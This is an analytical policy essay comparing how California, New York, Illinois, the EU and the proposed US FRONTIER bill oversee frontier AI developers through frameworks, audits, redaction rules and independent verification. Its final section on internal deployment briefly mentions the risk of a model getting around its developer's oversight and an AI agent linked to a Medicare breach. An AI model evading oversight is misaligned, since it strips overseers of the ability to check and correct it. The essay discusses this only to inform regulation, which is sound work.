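| FRONTIER bill, large developers | As its framework says, above a federal minimum | Framework, model reports, incident reports, yearly audit report | The auditor, and the Commerce Department for most documents | The auditor, on compliance only | The developer's framework, above a federal minimum |
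| FRONTIER bill, very large developers | The same | The same, plus an assessment at least every six months | A licensed assessor, the Commerce Department and the Attorney General | The licensed assessor, on adequacy | Whether the model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk |

The three state laws put most of their duties on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before. The FRONTIER bill also counts spending. It defines a "large" developer as one that had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, and a "very large" one as one that had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. A start-up that spent $3 billion and had $200 million in revenue over those three years would be a large developer under the bill but not under the state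 laws. A laboratory that spends billions but has no revenue would not be a large developer under either.

### California and New York: publish and report

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a frontier AI framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far they involved outside evaluators. They must confidentially send the state's Office of Emergency Services reports of critical safety incidents and periodic summaries of any assessment of the risks from models they use internally.

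The law leaves the choice of tests to the developer. Its framework must describe how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and checks models against them, and it must then do what it has described, so the duty to test is only as demanding as the developer makes it. A developer may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive passages from what it publishes if it explains the redactions and keeps the original for five years, but nobody outside the company has a right to compare the two versions. An earlier draft of the bill would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the bill passed.

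The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amended act, which takes effect in January 2027, drops that ban and follows California's text closely, but it requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write rules, so the act's requirements could grow without a new statute.

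The ban that was removed would have let a court review a developer's safety judgement and decide whether the risk was in fact unreasonable. Under the amended text, as in California, a court would mainly consider whether the company published what it had to, told the truth and kept to its framework.

### Illinois: an audit of compliance

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, goes further by requiring large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 1 January 2028. It is the first American state law on catastrophic AI risk to require an outside auditor.

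The auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the job, including the full text of anything the developer published with redactions. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises, keep the contents confidential, and take no copies or notes. The clause mentions materials but not staff interviews or direct access to models, although an auditor could argue that it needs them.

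The auditor then writes a report covering whether the developer substantially complied, where it deviated and why, how good its internal controls are, and what methods and information the auditor used. The developer receives the report and has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. If either asks for the report, the act entitles them to a version "with redactions". So the state learns hardly anything from the audit that the public cannot read on the company's website.

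One clause exempts any unredacted audit report the state holds from public-records requests, which suggests that the drafters expected the state to see such reports at times. But no clause entitles the state to get one. The attorney general could presumably obtain one in a lawsuit, but would first need enough evidence from other sources to sue.

An auditor can check whether the developer had good grounds for redacting its framework and model reports, because the audit covers the redaction rules. But the developer redacts the audit report after the auditor has finished, and nobody outside the company reviews those redactions before publication.

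The more basic limit is that the audit checks whether the developer followed its own framework, not whether the framework's tests work. Suppose a framework commits the developer to asking each new model 50 written questions about dangerous viruses and treating a score below 60% as safe. The auditor can establish that the staff asked the questions and marked the answers honestly, and may recommend improvements in how the company ensures compliance. The auditor's task does not include judging whether the quiz would detect a model that could help a novice. The required audit also does not cover incident reporting, which has its own section of the act.

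A developer can also change the standard by amending its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. A company that had promised an outside biology test before every release could drop the promise on 1 March, release a model on 2 March and explain itself on 31 March. An auditor would find that it had complied. The explanation would be public, and customers or journalists might object, but the model would already be in use.

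The act forbids the auditor and the developer to have a financial interest in each other, and forbids the developer to make payment depend on the audit's result. The auditor must also have staff or contractors with technical expertise in frontier safety. But the developer still chooses and pays its auditor, so the auditor still has the incentive that corrupted Gujarat's pollution audits. Illinois has no list of approved auditors, no limit on how long an auditor may serve the same developer, and no second team to repeat any of the work.

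Even so, the audit should catch some things that publication alone would miss. An auditor reading internal records can find that a company skipped a test it had promised, or ran it on a different version of the model.

### The EU: the regulator sees the most

European law makes developers disclose less to the public than the American state laws do, but more to the regulator. Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document how they trained and tested a model and to give that documentation to the Commission's AI Office on request. They have to publish only a summary of the training content. Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk". A model is presumed to fall into this category if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, including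 adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the model and report serious incidents.

This removes the option of staying ignorant, which a bare duty to disclose rewards. It doesn't fix a pass mark.

The Code of Practice sets out much of the detail for companies that sign it. A signatory gives the AI Office its safety framework and, normally by the time a model goes on the market, a report on the model's risks and why it considers them acceptable. Any redactions apply only to the public version, if there is one. A signatory must also bring in independent outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched in good time and found nobody qualified. Developers may use the second exception often because there are few qualified assessors. The signatory sets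 its own risk tiers and decides whether a model falls within them.

Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign in 2025. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show by other means that it does, so the Commission will probably ask it for more information.

The Commission's powers to check any of this began on 2 August 2026. Under Article 91 it can demand the documentation and any further information it needs to judge compliance. Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself if that information is not enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. It can require access through the developer's interface or by other technical means, including access to the source code. It can also appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. Because the Commission chooses these experts, the developer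 cannot reward a lenient assessor with future contracts. If the findings are bad, the Commission can require the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

These are the strongest powers in any AI law compared here, but the Commission has to decide to use them. Until it does, a developer's conclusion that its model is safe enough stands, which fits the definition of self-certification. Because the powers are new, it is unclear how aggressively the Commission will use them, or whether it has the staff to evaluate more than a few models a year. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

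### The FRONTIER bill: asking whether the safeguards are adequate

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require large developers to undergo a compliance audit similar to the one in Illinois. The auditor would have a clearer right of access to personnel and systems as well as documents. The audit would be narrower, covering only whether the developer complied with its own framework. But that framework would have to meet minimum requirements set by a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, so a company could no longer choose freely what it would be audited against.

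The government would also see more, because a developer that redacts a publication would have to send the Under Secretary the full text. The bill is unclear about whether this covers the audit report. One clause would have the developer send officials a redacted copy and give them access to a redacted version on request, while the general clause on redactions seems to require an unredacted copy of anything published with redactions. A single sentence could fix this, and it is worth fixing because it determines whether the government sees the auditor's full findings.

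The bill would require each very large developer to retain an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body licensed by the Under Secretary, to judge whether its framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate. The IVO could ask for access to unredacted records, staff and systems whenever it needed them. The developer could impose security rules only if they were reasonable and narrowly tailored. The IVO's report would have to describe any material limit on what it saw, so an assessor barred from taking notes could tell the government.

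The report would go to the Under Secretary and the developer simultaneously, at least every six months. From then on the bill sets a timetable:

- within 14 days, the developer tells the IVO what it has done or will do about the recommendations
- within another seven days, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether that is enough
- by day 30, the developer sends the Under Secretary its own account, including that opinion, and publishes a redacted version of the IVO's report.

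If an official thinks the published version leaves out too much, the Under Secretary can review the cuts. An IVO has seven days to report new information that overturns an earlier finding, and 72 hours to alert the Secretary of Commerce if it sees an imminent catastrophic risk.

In Illinois, the developer holds the only full copy of the report and prepares the version that everyone else reads. Simultaneous delivery under the bill would give the government the assessor's report before the developer could edit it, although the bill doesn't prohibit an IVO from showing its client a draft.

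A model can meet the IVO's standard without safeguards that would be well worth their cost. Safeguards are acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of how likely and how large each is. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has expected benefits of $50 billion and a 1% chance of causing a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion, so the model passes. Now suppose that a further safeguard costing $100 million would halve the chance of disaster. It would reduce expected harm by $5 billion, fifty times its cost, but the definition doesn't require it because the model already passes. The bill also doesn't specify whose benefits count, or how to estimate the probability of a catastrophe for which there is no historical record. Each applicant for a licence would propose its own methods and benchmarks,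 and the Under Secretary would approve or reject them.

A bad report does not stop a release either. The bill requires the developer to respond to the IVO's recommendations and penalises it for failing to, but does not itself require the developer to follow them. Commerce could write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, and the Secretary could suspend a model in an emergency. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* explains that a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only on a fresh finding. In a wide range of cases where a report is critical but no catastrophe is imminent, the developer could respond to the IVO and release the model anyway.

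The rules on the IVO's independence are stronger than those for auditors in Illinois. An applicant would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and report where its money comes from. It would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. That would give it a reason to put its doubts in writing. But the developer would still choose the IVO, so the IVO would be under pressure to please developers unless the Under Secretary's conflict-of-interest rules dealt with this. Under the bill, a person injured in a catastrophe could sue an IVO only for wilful misconduct, and would have to prove it by clear and convincing evidence. This near-immunity might draw more organisations into a market that has too few, but it would also remove one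 reason for assessors to be careful.

SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, proposed state-approved private certifying bodies and, in its original form, gave certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. That defence would have made even a lenient certificate valuable to the developer buying it, so the quality of the certifiers would have mattered even more. AB 1405, introduced in California the same year, would have AI auditors enrol with a state agency, with a public list of auditors and a way to report misconduct. It concerns who may audit and does not require any developer to have an audit.

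### Support for the bill and objections to it

Reps. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, first released a broader discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, in June 2026. Besides frontier models, it covered subjects such as workforce training, AI literacy, cybersecurity and international standards, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would have overridden state laws for three years and that one safety group complained it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The sponsors spent seven weeks revising the parts that concern the Commerce Department, and those parts became the FRONTIER Act.

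According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), the House received the bill as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026, with three sponsors from each party, and referred it to two committees, which still had it in September. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January 2027, though its sponsors could reintroduce it.

OpenAI endorsed parts of it in September. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* notes that the company had supported state AI laws before, but never a federal requirement for outsiders to assess developers' work. OpenAI is large enough to need an IVO itself, so the requirement would burden it, but it would also benefit from a single federal regime replacing the state ones.

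The revisions won over some critics. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, opposed the June draft but endorsed the new bill, according to a release on Capitol Releases. In a statement also carried there, Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes the auditing of AI companies, called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date but asked for further changes. AVERI would be expected to approve of the auditing clauses, so its approval of the narrower preemption is more significant.

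That preemption remains the main objection. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), criticises the bill for overriding state safeguards and giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. The bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. The summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names the existing California, New York and Illinois laws as targets, despite the word "new". States would keep their general laws, their rules for people who use AI systems and their protections for children. Their attorneys general could also opt in to receive federal reports and sue over violations.

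The new preemption covers a narrower subject than the draft's, but it has no expiry date. It also seems to start too soon. Developers would have a year after enactment to publish a framework and hire an auditor, and the IVO requirement would begin a year or more after the first licence. The bill sets no such delay for preemption. As the bill is written, California could lose the power to enforce its framework rules up to a year before the federal ones began.

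Supporters of preemption rightly argue that a developer shouldn't have to write four versions of one report, and Illinois has already dealt with this without preemption. Its act directs the state to designate federal rules that are at least as strict on incident reporting and outside audits. A developer can declare that it will follow those rules, and Illinois treats it as complying with the state act to the extent that it does. If it breaks the federal rules, it also breaks the Illinois act. This avoids duplication while letting the state enforce the rules alongside the federal government. If Congress weakened the federal rules, the state could withdraw the designation.

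### One test result under each regime

A hypothetical case shows how much each regime leaves to the developer's judgement. Staff at a very large developer find that a new model raises novices' success rate from 10% to 25% at one difficult step in making a pathogen. The company's framework calls for stronger safeguards if a model provides "substantial" help. The staff decide that an increase of 15 percentage points is not substantial, and the company releases the model.

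In California and New York, the company publishes a summary that says the model stayed below the threshold. Both states forbid the company to mislead, but neither requires anyone to check its reasoning. In Illinois, an auditor confirms within the year that the staff ran the test and followed the decision procedure, and reports compliance. If the framework had set the threshold at "more than 10 percentage points", the auditor would have caught the breach. A company with vague thresholds is therefore less likely to fail an audit.

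In the EU, a company that has signed the Code sends the AI Office its results and its reasons for calling the risk acceptable. An official who doubts them can ask for the data, order a new evaluation and in the end require safeguards, but the company's judgement stands if no official reads the report closely.

Under the FRONTIER bill, an IVO would have to judge for itself whether the safeguards were adequate and tell the government its conclusion. This is the only regime here that requires someone other than the developer to make that judgment. But the IVO's next report might come up to six months after the release.

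None of these regimes requires developers to get approval before releasing a model. In all of them, the developer decides whether the model is safe enough to put on the market. The regimes differ in how soon others can dispute that decision and how much information they have when they do.

### Models that regulators do not know exist

Every regime so far works better for models that the developer sells than for those it uses internally, such as the OpenAI agent behind the Medicare breach. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, a paper from January 2026, finds three gaps in how the American and European rules of 2025 treat internal systems: it is often unclear whether the rules apply to them, one-time assessments miss later changes, and regulators lack the information to know what to look for.

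The uncertainty over scope comes from the definitions. In Illinois, to "deploy" a model is to make it available to a third party, so internal use does not trigger a public report on it. European law applies to models placed on the market. A recital, one of the Act's explanatory notes, says that a provider's own model should not count as on the market if it is used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that writes a company's code and runs its experiments might or might not fit that description, because the recital does not settle whether research is essential to a product that comes out of it a year later.

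The American laws also address internal use. Illinois requires a large developer's framework to cover it, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight, and requires a summary of any assessment of such risks every three months. But the developer can set another "reasonable schedule" just by writing to the state. The FRONTIER bill has the same three-month rule, but the Under Secretary would have to agree to any other schedule. Under either rule, a developer could start using a model internally the day after a summary and run it for three months before the next one was due. That next summary would mention the model only if the developer had assessed it.

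A summary sent every few months can also be out of date before it arrives, because developers keep changing their internal models. The FRONTIER bill handles this better, because an IVO's monitoring would be continuous and would explicitly cover internal use.

The hardest gap to close is undisclosed models, because an assessor with a right of access "upon request" can't request information about a model they don't know exists. From 2027 Illinois will require large developers to register, but the registration lists only a company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, not its models. The FRONTIER bill's registration uses the same list. An IVO might learn of a hidden model from staff interviews or computing records, but an ordinary audit can miss a model the company conceals.

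The EU comes closest to a solution. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the computing threshold or the provider learns that it will. This can happen before training ends, so the Commission may learn of a model long before its release. But the EU's rule is also tied to the market, so a company could argue that the Act doesn't cover a model it never intends to sell.

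A better rule would tie the notice to the training run or the first internal use, whether or not the company planned a release. EU chemicals law already does something similar for substances a company uses only in research. The notice could be confidential and short, giving only an identification number, the date, the computing power used, and what staff may do with the model. It would reveal very little about how the company built the model, and an auditor could check it against the company's computing records.
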